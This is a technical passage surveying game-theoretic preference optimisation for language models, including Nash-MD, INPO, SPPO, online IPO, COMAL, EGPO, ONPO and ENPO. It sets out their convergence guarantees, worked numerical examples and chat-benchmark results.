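### Pulling the policy back towards the reference

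One way to stop the circling is to add a KL penalty to both players' payoffs, with strength $\beta$ as in reward training. The game then has a single equilibrium, the regularised equilibrium. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, apply online mirror descent to this game, a method that takes a step towards higher payoff while charging for distance from the current policy. They motivate the charge by the instability of a plain best response, which can land far from the policy it responds to. The resulting method, INPO, uses the update

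$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\;e^{\eta\,\mathcal{P}(y\succ\pi_t)}$$

Each step shrinks the policy's departure from the reference policy by the fraction $\eta\beta$, then adds the new win rates. If training starts at the reference policy, the weight on old win rates decays geometrically. With $\eta\beta = 0.1$, a policy from ten rounds ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. The policy is again a softened best response to its own past, but recent rounds count more, and the strength of the penalty settles at $\beta$ instead of fading to zero.

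Nash-MD, by Munos and colleagues, differs from INPO only in the opponent. It measures win rates against a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, proportional to $\pi_t^{1-\eta\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\eta\beta}$, instead of against $\pi_t$. Training needs only two models, the current one and the reference.

In the worked example, suppose the reference policy gives each reply a third and $\beta = 0.1$. INPO moves the shares from 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 to 0.582, 0.220 and 0.198, and Nash-MD moves them to 0.582, 0.219 and 0.199. The share of reply 1 now falls under both rules, and the choice of opponent makes little difference in a single step. The regularised equilibrium is about 0.403, 0.313 and 0.284, which is closer to the reference policy than the original equilibrium was. For idealised policies with a separate probability for every reply, both papers prove that the last iterate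 converges to this equilibrium if the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule.

A real network can't carry out the Nash-MD update exactly. Munos and colleagues instead draw one reply $y$ from the current policy and one reply $y'$ from the mixture, then change the parameters to make $y$ more likely in proportion to

$$\mathcal{P}(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

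This update takes one small gradient step instead of solving the optimisation problem that the theory requires. It also replaces the shrinking weight $\eta\beta$ on the reference policy with a fixed weight $\alpha$ that the developer tunes. The model trains only against itself at $\alpha = 0$ and only against the reference policy at $\alpha = 1$.

Fixing $\alpha$ changes where training ends. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that at the fixed point the mixture is an equilibrium but the trained policy is not. The mixture solves a game with the stronger penalty $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, which is 14% higher than $\beta$ at $\alpha = 0.125$ and a third higher at $\alpha = 0.25$. The trained policy is a best response to that mixture under the original penalty. A developer who ships the trained policy is therefore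 not shipping the equilibrium, though the two are close when $\alpha$ is small.

Sampling from the mixture is also approximate. Computing its exact probabilities requires a sum over all possible replies, so Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' next-token distributions at each step, which gives a different result. Suppose both models open with token A half the time and token B half the time. After A, one model continues with C 90% of the time and D 10%, while the other does the reverse. After B, both choose C and D equally often. An equal geometric mixture of whole replies opens with A only 37.5% of the time, because it gives more weight to replies on which the models agree. The token-by-token version doesn't account for later disagreement, so it opens with A half the time. Munos and colleagues left the analysis of this gap to future work.

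### Averaging parameters is not mixing policies

Munos and colleagues also propose Nash-EMA, which is closer to fictitious play. The opponent is one extra copy of the network whose parameters are an exponential moving average of the parameters over training. This copy stands in for the mixture of past policies, so the method stores only one extra model.

But a network with averaged parameters doesn't generally behave like a mixture of the original networks. In the simplest case, a policy's parameters are the log-probabilities of the three replies in the running example, and averaging the parameters of two such policies gives their geometric mixture.

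| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.800 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.055 |
| Policy B | 0.001 | 0.800 | 0.199 | 0.153 |
| Equal mixture of A and B | 0.4005 | 0.4005 | 0.199 | 0.009 |
| Average of their parameters | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.779 | 0.136 |

The mixture is close to the equilibrium. Averaging the parameters instead produces a policy that gives reply 3 nearly 78% of the time, although neither original policy gives it more than 20% of the time. A policy that always gives reply 1 beats this averaged policy in 63.6% of comparisons.

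Munos and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged network is not guaranteed to match the mixture, but cite earlier deep-learning work to argue that it may be a reasonable first-order approximation. That is plausible for checkpoints from nearby points in training, where a small change in parameters changes the probabilities almost linearly. It is less plausible for policies on opposite sides of a cycle, which are the policies fictitious play needs to mix. Nash-MD also averages log-probabilities, but its convergence proof uses the resulting geometric mixture directly, not as an approximation to another mixture.

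### Fitting the update with a loss function

Reinforcement learning is hard to keep stable on large models, so several groups rewrite the update as a loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimise. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) do this for the multiplicative-weights rule in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Their method, SPPO, shares its full name with SPO, but the two groups worked independently.

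Rearranging the rule gives the change that each reply's log-probability should undergo:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} = \eta\,\mathcal{P}(y\succ\pi_t\mid x) - \log Z_t(x)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the current policy, so it is a fixed target during the round. The developer draws replies from $\pi_t$, computes the target for each, and fits the new policy by least squares. If the network can represent the exact update, that update has zero error on every reply and so minimises the loss.

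Both terms of the target need estimating. For the win rate, Wu and colleagues draw five replies to each prompt, compare them all with each other and average, with each reply tying against itself. They replace $\log Z_t$ with the constant $\eta/2$, which leaves the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \eta\Big(\hat{\mathcal{P}}(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right]$$

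where $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ is the estimated win rate. A reply that ties on average keeps its probability, and a reply that wins more than half the time gains.

The constant $\eta/2$ is the lowest value that $\log Z_t$ can take, so the targets are never too low and may be much too high. In the worked step, with $\eta = 1$, the true value is 0.5007, so the error is negligible. But Wu and colleagues use $\eta = 1{,}000$ in their experiments. If the preference model ranks all replies in a strict order, their formula gives $\log Z_t \approx 993$. The exact update would then raise the probability of only those replies that win more than 99.3% of comparisons, while the loss pushes up every reply that wins more than half. They chose $\eta/2$ because it is correct if preferences between replies are like coin tosses, and they suggest tuning it.

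A step size of 1,000 is also far from the theory. In the three-reply example, one exact update would make reply 2 nearly 6 million times as likely as reply 1. Exact updates would therefore come very close to fictitious play, with a last iterate that jumps between single replies. In practice the network never gets that far. The target for a reply that wins 60% of comparisons is to become $e^{100}$ times as likely, but Wu and colleagues train for only three rounds, each with one pass over 20,000 prompts at a low learning rate. The loss therefore mainly sets the direction of training. Their theorem covers the average of all the policies, for a step size that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but they evaluate the model from the last round.

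DPO and its relatives depend only on the gap between the winning and losing replies, so training can widen the gap by making both less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further. SPPO fits each reply to its own target, so it would penalise a fall in the winner's probability. *S-SPPO* (2026) is a later, semantically calibrated version of SPPO.

### Losses that need only pairwise choices

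Calandriello and colleagues found that an existing loss leads to the regularised equilibrium once its data come from the current policy. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) takes recorded pairs and fits the winner's log-ratio to the reference policy, less the loser's, to the constant $1/(2\beta)$ by least squares. With a fixed dataset, this trains the best response to whatever policy wrote the replies. In online IPO, the current policy writes both replies and a preference model chooses between them. The loss is then stationary exactly when

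$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathcal{P}(y\succ\pi)/\beta}$$

The policy appears on both sides, so it is a best response to itself and therefore the regularised equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the expected gradient points in the same direction as in plain self-play with a KL penalty. The practical difference is that each comparison updates the probabilities of both replies, which can make the gradient less noisy.

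Online DPO doesn't share this property. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, the reference policy gives each half the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. Online IPO settles where A's log-probability exceeds B's by $(0.6 - 0.5)/\beta = 1$, so the policy gives A 73% of the time. Online DPO uses the log-odds of the preference, $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$, in place of the 0.1 margin. The difference in log-probability is then 4.05, and the policy gives A 98% of the time. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two replies the methods agree only when preferences are evenly split.

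INPO uses a similar loss to make its own update. For a winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, both drawn from $\pi_t$, it minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \eta\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - (1-\eta\beta)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2$$

Taking the difference between two replies removes $\log Z_t$, so there is no need to replace it with a constant. The loss doesn't need exact win rates either, because each reply's opponent is a random draw from the current policy, which makes a single win or loss a noisy but unbiased estimate of the reply's win rate. Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove that, on average, this loss equals the loss with exact win rates up to a constant, and that the INPO update is its only minimiser.

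The proof requires both replies to be independent draws from the current policy. In their experiments, Zhang, Yu and colleagues draw eight replies, find the best and the worst with a tournament of eleven comparisons, and train on those two. The tournament needs fewer comparisons than the 28 required to compare every pair, and training on the best and worst replies gives a clearer signal. But these two replies are no longer independent draws, so the proof of equality doesn't apply to them.

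Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues published in 2024, also starts from the multiplicative-weights update. As Wu and colleagues describe it, DNO uses a cross-entropy loss to fit predicted gaps between two replies' win rates to the true gaps. Because accurate win rates are hard to get, the practical version uses the DPO loss over several rounds instead. It also adds GPT-4 replies to the training data and uses GPT-4 to score replies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues class this version as online DPO. If so, the result of Calandriello and colleagues applies, and the practical version does not generally target a Nash equilibrium.

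### Self-play towards a different end point

Other methods are called self-play but do not involve the preference game. The best known is SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. In each round, the current model writes its own replies to prompts that already have human-written replies. DPO then trains the next model on the paired replies, with the human reply always counted as the winner and the model's reply as the loser.

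No one compares the replies in SPIN, so training doesn't use people's preferences. Training stops changing the model once its replies have the same distribution as the human ones, because the winners' and losers' effects on the parameters then cancel out. Suppose the human writers gave reply A 70% of the time and reply B 30%, while 60% of readers prefer A. SPIN settles at 70/30, and a policy that always gives A beats it 53% to 47%. Because SPIN ends up reproducing the distribution of its training data, *Language Alignment via Nash-learning and Adaptive feedback* (Azarafrooz and Faal, 2024) classes it as a form of supervised fine-tuning.

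In self-rewarding language models, another 2024 method, the model compares its own replies and trains on the results with DPO. Because the judge changes whenever the model does, the payoffs change too, and the equilibrium theorems for a fixed preference game don't apply. Azarafrooz and Faal train two copies that judge each other's replies, so their method again needs a second model, and its payoffs also change during training. They argue that play converges on average, but they don't guarantee that the last iterate does.

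## How the penalty for departing from the reference model changes the guarantee

The last iterates of Nash-MD, INPO and online IPO converge, so a developer can ship a single model. But they converge to the regularised equilibrium, while the guarantee of winning at least half of all comparisons applies to the equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) treats this difference as the main flaw of these methods. How serious it is depends on the rival and on the strength $\beta$ of the penalty.

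### How often a rival can beat the regularised equilibrium

With the penalty, the first player's payoff is

$$\mathcal{P}_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Each player pays for its own departure from the reference policy and gains from the opponent's. At the regularised equilibrium both players use the same policy, $\pi^*_\beta$, and each gets one half. No opponent can push the payoff of $\pi^*_\beta$ below one half, so its win rate in the original game satisfies

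$$\mathcal{P}(\pi^*_\beta \succ \pi') \;\geq\; \tfrac12 - \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] \;\geq\; \tfrac12 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If $\beta = 0.01$, a rival that is 5 nats from the reference policy wins at most 55% of comparisons (a nat is the unit of divergence for natural logarithms). Such a rival can still be fairly strong, since a policy that keeps only the best 0.7% of the reference policy's replies is 5 nats away.

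A rival that always gives the same reply is much further from the reference policy, because its divergence is minus the logarithm of that reply's probability under that policy. A reply of 200 tokens at 0.5 nats each (a typical probability of 61% per token) is 100 nats away. The formula then limits the rival's win rate to 150%, and at this $\beta$ it is uninformative beyond 50 nats. Even an ordinary long reply is improbable, because the reference policy could have worded it in many other ways.

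The equilibrium policy can lose to a rival that is far from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy writes one excellent reply with probability $e^{-100}$ and otherwise writes mediocre replies, all equally good. Everyone prefers the excellent reply. At equilibrium, its odds against the mediocre replies are $e^{-100}\cdot e^{0.5/\beta}$, or $e^{-50}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. The equilibrium policy therefore almost never gives the excellent reply, and it loses almost every comparison to a rival that always does.

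This worst case occurs only when an excellent reply has no near-equivalents. If the reference policy produces a group of equally good replies with a combined probability of $e^{-5}$, a rival that samples from the whole group is only 5 nats from the reference policy, and the 55% limit applies. The limit also applies to a rival that always gives one reply from the group, since all of them do equally well against the equilibrium. The guarantee fails only against rivals whose advantage comes from replies that the reference policy almost never produces in any wording.

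The bound can also be loose. In the running three-reply example, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, it limits every rival's win rate to 61%, but the best rival, which always gives reply 1, has a win rate of 51.8%.

### A smaller penalty means slower convergence

A developer could shrink this bias by making $\beta$ very small, but training then converges more slowly. For Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues show how each exact update changes the divergence $D_t = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_t)$:

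$$D_{t+1} \leq (1-\eta_t\beta)\,D_t + 2\eta_t^2$$

The first term shrinks the divergence, and the second adds an error that grows with the step size $\eta_t$. With a fixed step size the bound levels off at $2\eta/\beta$, so the steps have to shrink. Choosing $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$ gives

$$D_T \leq \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}$$

Reaching a divergence of 0.01 takes about 80,000 exact updates at $\beta = 0.1$ and 8 million at $\beta = 0.01$. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.01 still allows the policy's win rate against a given rival to differ from the equilibrium's by up to 7 percentage points. Lowering this limit to one point takes fifty times as many updates.

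Nash-MD's bound is uninformative for short training runs. The regularised equilibrium can't win more than 100% of comparisons against the reference policy, so by the inequality above it is at most $1/(2\beta)$ nats from that policy. At $\beta = 0.1$ this limit is 5 nats, and it holds before any training. Nash-MD's bound is 200 nats after three updates and takes about 160 updates to fall to 5.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove a faster rate for the INPO update with a fixed step size of at most $\beta/(\beta^2+0.5)$, which is about $2\beta$ when $\beta$ is small. Each update then multiplies the bound on the divergence by $1-\eta\beta/2$. Starting from the reference policy, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 630 updates at $\beta = 0.1$ and 85,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. The step size has to be limited because of the circling described in the previous section. Each step pushes the policy outwards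 by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$, while the penalty pulls it back by an amount proportional to $\eta\beta$, so the pull is stronger than the push only if $\eta$ is small compared with $\beta$.

### Moving the reference policy

The penalty can stay large if the reference policy is updated. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. COMAL uses the same scheme, with INPO as the solver. Both papers prove that the last iterate converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

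A short calculation shows why. Let $\pi_k$ be the current reference policy, $\pi_{k+1}$ the regularised equilibrium around it, and $\pi^*$ an equilibrium of the original game. Since $\pi_{k+1}$ is a softened best response to itself,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{k+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_k) - \frac1\beta\Big[\mathcal{P}(\pi^*\succ\pi_{k+1})-\tfrac12\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k)$$

The bracket is never negative, because $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against any policy. Each move therefore brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$ by at least as much as the policy moved, whatever the value of $\beta$. In the three-reply example at $\beta = 0.1$, the uniform reference policy has an exploitability of 0.025. The first solution lowers it to 0.018 and the second to 0.006. In the excellent-reply example, each move multiplies that reply's odds by $e^{50}$. The policy gives that reply half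 the time after two moves and almost always after three.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues also tested the methods on a simulated cycle of three replies, with win rates of 90%, 90% and 80%. Plain mirror descent and SPPO circled, and repeated DPO jumped between policies that nearly always gave a single reply. INPO settled, but not at the original equilibrium, which only COMAL reached.

Neither paper proves how many times the reference policy must be reset. Both give a linear rate for each regularised game, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per update, but a developer can't easily tell when a game is solved. Wang and colleagues therefore reset the reference policy after a fixed number of steps. In COMAL's language-model runs, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues reset it when training begins to converge or overfit.

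Whether the original equilibrium is the better target is also debatable. Wang and colleagues object that the regularised equilibrium does not reflect true human preferences. Munos and colleagues include the penalty because the preference model may be more accurate on replies similar to the reference policy's, and because developers may want to stay close to a model they know to be safe. If the preference model is wrong about the "excellent" reply, a fixed reference policy keeps the error out of the trained model, while a moving one leads the model to give only that reply.

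### Looking one step ahead

Other methods change the update itself. The plain multiplicative-weights update cycles because it responds to the opponent's current policy, which is about to change in the same way. Extragradient methods first take a trial step, measure win rates against the trial policy, and then take the real step from the original policy using those win rates.

In the previous section's worked step, the plain update raised the divergence from the equilibrium from 0.1136 to 0.1144. Using win rates against the trial policy instead gives shares of 0.607, 0.207 and 0.185, and the divergence falls to 0.1129. Each share differs by only about a tenth of a percentage point between the two updates, but that is enough to make the policy spiral towards the equilibrium instead of away from it.

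Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) apply this to the regularised game in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* and prove that each update multiplies the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by $1-\eta\beta$. For the original game, they use a uniform reference policy. With $N$ possible replies, no policy diverges from it by more than $\log N$ nats. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/(4\log N)$ then reduces the duality gap of the last iterate to $\varepsilon$ after about $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

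However, the step size can be at most $1/(\beta+2N+1)$. With three replies and $\beta = 0.01$, halving the divergence takes about 490 updates. With the $10^{51}$ possible ten-token replies from the first section, it takes about $10^{53}$ updates. A language model also can't use a uniform reference policy, because that policy would write random tokens.

Zhou and colleagues also allow for random errors in the estimated win rates. However long training runs, these errors leave a divergence of up to $4\sigma^2\log(3N)/\beta$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds their variance. With 100 comparisons per reply, three replies and $\beta = 0.01$, the bound is 2.2 nats. Making more comparisons per update lowers it.

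Extragradient methods measure win rates twice per update, while optimistic methods measure them once and reuse the previous round's win rates for the trial step. In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) present an optimistic method called ONPO, which drops the penalty and works on the original game. They prove that the average iterate's duality gap after $T$ rounds is at most $4\sqrt{D}/T$, compared with $4\sqrt{D}/\sqrt{T}$ for plain self-play, where $D$ is the largest divergence any policy can have from the starting policy. From a uniform start on ten-token replies, $D$ is about 118, so guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes about 430 rounds instead of 190,000. Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest that a developer who trains for three rounds could deploy the mixture of iterates, but the bound at $T = 3$ is 14, which guarantees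 nothing because the gap can't exceed 1.

The last iterate of ONPO converges exponentially fast if the equilibrium is unique. But if two wordings of an answer do equally well against every other reply, a policy can shift probability between them without changing any win rate, so an equilibrium that uses either wording is not unique. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that some equilibrium gives every reply positive probability. Under this condition, it shows that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), which is the same rule as ONPO when updates are exact, converges exponentially fast after an initial phase.

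If $p$ is the smallest probability in the limiting equilibrium, the bound on the initial phase grows like $N^2/p^6$, a factor of at least 100 million for ten replies. Chen, Zhou and colleagues don't think the bound is tight. They also cite a 2024 result by Cai and colleagues that the last iterate of OMWU can converge arbitrarily slowly even when each player has only two moves.

### Training a network instead of a table

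All these proofs use tabular policies, which have a separate parameter for every reply to every prompt. Changing one parameter of a network changes the probabilities of many replies at once, and the objective is no longer convex. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies online IPO for networks trained on sampled gradients.

The last iterate of this method provably converges to the regularised equilibrium if $\beta m \geq G^2$, where $G$ limits how fast the policy can change with the parameters and $m$ measures how steep the objective must be wherever the policy is still exploitable. The condition ensures that the best response doesn't move faster than training can follow. The proof also requires the batch size to grow during training.

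For a tabular policy and a single prompt, reaching an exploitability of $\varepsilon$ in the regularised game takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. For a well-behaved class of network-like policies and many prompts, it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$, and the network's limited capacity adds an error that training can't remove. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these come to 10,000 and 100 million comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

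Tiapkin and colleagues don't know whether training needs the condition on $\beta$ or only their proof does. In their simulations with small $\beta$, exploitability did not always fall steadily. They propose a proximal-point method, which adds a second penalty for departing from the previous solution, solves that easier game approximately, and repeats. They prove that this method converges without the condition on $\beta$. It keeps the penalty for departing from the reference policy, so it still converges to the regularised equilibrium. Without the reference penalty, it would be COMAL. Mirror Prox, which Arkadi Nemirovski introduced in 2004, approximates each proximal step with a trial step and a real step, as extragradient methods do.

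### Good replies that training never samples

An exact update raises the odds of the excellent reply by the full $e^{50}$ even while its probability is $e^{-100}$. Real training learns only about replies that it draws, and nobody will ever draw that one. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, turn this into a theorem about INPO. They construct a preference game in which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the duality gap stays above a fixed constant for all of the first $T$ rounds, as long as

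$$4n(T+1) \leq \delta\,e^{1/(4\beta)}$$

where $n$ is the batch size. At $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, INPO can draw 1.8 billion samples without closing the gap. The theorem shows that such games exist, and doesn't establish that real preferences resemble them. It does show that a small penalty can be exponentially expensive, whereas the cost in exact updates grows only like $1/\beta^2$.

Their remedy, ENPO, trains a second policy as an explorer. In each round:

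1. The developer draws pairs of replies, one from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and estimates how often each reply beats the current policy.
2. The new policy fits the usual update on these data. An extra term rewards it for giving high probability to replies that the current policy has just written, which keeps the step from going too far.
3. The next explorer is the policy whose replies would best expose a disagreement between the new policy and some alternative that the data haven't yet ruled out.

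ENPO's regret, its total shortfall over the rounds, grows like $\sqrt{T}$, without the exponential factor. The theorem assumes a finite set of policies that contains the equilibrium, and round $t$ uses on the order of $t^3$ comparisons. The guarantee applies to the mixture of all policies or to the one with the smallest duality gap, which the developer would have to identify. A variant called BENPO has regret that grows only like $\log T$, but it must solve a game exactly in each round. For language models, Nan and colleagues use DENPO, a version that needs less computation and replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation. DENPO beat INPO on several chat benchmarks, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

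### Conditions of the proofs and settings in use

The table lists what each method's theory establishes. Except in the last three rows, the rates are for tabular policies and exact updates.

| Method | Equilibrium | Iterate | Rate | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play (SPO, SPPO) | original | average | gap at most $4\sqrt{D/T}$ | small step size |
| Nash-MD | regularised | last | divergence at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ | shrinking step size |
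| INPO | regularised | last | factor $1-\eta\beta/2$ per update | $\eta$ at most about $2\beta$ |
| MPO | original | last | none stated overall | regularised games nearly solved |
| COMAL | original | last | none stated overall | an equilibrium that gives every reply |
| EGPO | regularised | last | factor $1-\eta\beta$ per update | $\eta$ below $1/(2N)$ |
| EGPO, small $\beta$ | original | last | gap $\varepsilon$ after about $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$ updates | same, and a uniform reference policy |
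| ONPO | original | average | gap at most $4\sqrt{D}/T$ | for the last iterate, a unique equilibrium |
| OMWU | original | last | exponential after an initial phase | an equilibrium that gives every reply |
| Online IPO, network | regularised | last | exponential with exact gradients | $\beta m \geq G^2$, smoothness |
| Proximal-point self-play | regularised | last | converges with high probability | smoothness |
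| ENPO | regularised | average or best | regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ | finite set of policies, growing batches |

The condition that some equilibrium gives every reply a positive probability is unrealistic for language models. An equilibrium policy can only give replies that win half their comparisons against it, so every possible string, including one word repeated 200 times, would have to do that well. The condition also fails if there is a Condorcet winner, a reply preferred to every other reply. COMAL's convergence may not depend on the condition, since Wang and colleagues state the same result without it. OMWU's convergence rate does, because it contains the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives any reply.

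Some methods define each new policy as the solution of an inner optimisation, but developers run only a few gradient steps on it, so the updates are not exact. In simulated games, Chen, Zhou and colleagues found that SPPO, MPO and ONPO all failed to converge with ten inner steps per update. SPPO's failure is unsurprising, since its theory covers only the average policy. EGPO and OMWU need a single gradient step for each half of the update, but their losses compare replies drawn uniformly from all possible replies. For their language model, Zhou and colleagues approximated this by sampling from the current policy with extra randomness.

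The settings used in practice are far from those in the theorems. Nan and colleagues train an 8-billion-parameter model with INPO at a default $\beta$ of 0.0025, which makes the bias small for rivals near the reference policy. A rival 5 nats away wins at most 51.3% of the time. But INPO's convergence rate holds only for step sizes up to about 0.005, and at that size, halving the bound takes about 110,000 updates. Nan and colleagues train for three rounds with a step size of 133, about 27,000 times the limit. As with SPPO, the network's actual steps are smaller than a step size of 133 would imply, but the theorem doesn't cover partial updates either.

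## Experiments with preference self-play

The theorems don't cover the settings used in practice, so the evidence for these methods comes from experiments. In a toy game, researchers can check how close play comes to an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues do this for Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and find that the last iterate of standard deep reinforcement learning converges poorly. Nobody can compute a best response to a language model, so the experiments below report win rates against particular rivals. A policy can have a high win rate against those rivals even if some other rival would beat it.

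### The summarisation study of 2023

Munos and colleagues ran the first of these experiments on TL;DR, a dataset of online posts with short summaries. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human choices. Starting from a smaller model trained to imitate human summaries, they trained one policy with ordinary reward training and the others with the game methods, for 10,000 steps each. PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google model not used in training, then judged 2,000 comparisons between each pair of policies.

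Plain self-play won 48.9% of its comparisons with the reward-trained policy, which is a tie given a margin of error of up to 2.3 points. Nash-MD won 59.8% when its opponent mixture put a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy. At weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 it won 51.9%, 56.1% and 50.1%, and at higher weights it lost. The dip at 0.25 is too large to be sampling error in the judge's comparisons, so separate training runs probably differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the weight. The 59.8% is also the best result from six settings, so it is biased upward. The final policies of Nash-EMA won 46.8% and 32.0%, and Munos and colleagues suggest that its averaged parameters may be a poor substitute for a mixture of past policies.

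They call the study a proof of concept and don't claim that the game methods are better. They note that a fair comparison is hard because one side learns from a preference model and the other from a reward model. On held-out human choices, the preference model was right about 78% of the time and the reward model about 76%. They also used the same settings for all the game methods instead of tuning each one.

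### Three rounds of training on chat models

Later experiments covered general chat. Wu and colleagues tested SPPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five replies to each prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. The model was then trained on the best and worst replies. They ran online versions of DPO and IPO in the same way.

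The main benchmark in these experiments is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with its own replies. The length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. With 805 instructions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length, round 3 (characters) | Round 3 against start, judged by PairRM |
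|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 17.1 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 | 2,163 | 78.1% |
| Online DPO | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 | 2,189 | 75.0% |
| Online IPO | 17.1 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 2,760 | 80.9% |

SPPO's lead is smaller over a DPO model that the company Snorkel trained from the same starting model, also with PairRM and three rounds. That model scored 26.4 on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, SPPO scored 23.3, Snorkel's model 20.7 and the starting model 12.6. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, the three scored almost the same, at 7.59, 7.58 and 7.51. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 22.9 to 38.8.

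Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested INPO on a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, also for three rounds. They compared methods under two training judges, an ordinary reward model and a preference model.

| Method | Training judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Online DPO | reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| Online DPO | preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 |
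| SPPO | preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| INPO without KL penalty | reward model | 35.4 | 33.6 |
| INPO | reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| INPO without KL penalty | preference model | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| INPO | preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 |

With the preference model, INPO led online DPO by 14.1 points on AlpacaEval and 8.2 on Arena-Hard. The lead was smaller on tests with fixed answers. Across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, INPO averaged 60.0, SPPO 59.5, online DPO 58.8 and the starting model 55.5. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, online DPO was slightly ahead.

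### Where the gains come from

Much of the improvement comes from steps that don't involve equilibria. After one round on Mistral, SPPO gained 7.7 points on AlpacaEval, and DPO and IPO gained 6.7 each. All three methods sample fresh replies from the current model, use a judge to pick the best and the worst, and train on the resulting pairs. Picking alone raised the score from 17.1 to 22.5 when PairRM chose the best of 16 replies from the original Mistral model.

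Extra rounds helped SPPO, but DPO and IPO ended below their first-round scores. The details of a run matter as much as the choice of method. Snorkel's DPO model and the DPO run by Wu and colleagues used the same starting model, judge and number of rounds, yet finished 4.1 points apart.

Circular preferences, one of the main arguments for the game, explain little of the gain. Even with the reward model as the judge, which rules out cycles, INPO beat online DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues also played eleven models against each other with PairRM as the judge, and all 55 results fit a single ranking with no cycles. PairRM doesn't produce many cycles among single replies either. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found a cycle in 1.4% of triples of model-written summaries, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.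 The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores missed PairRM's win probabilities by an average of 3.1 percentage points. These figures describe PairRM, and people's preferences may be more circular.

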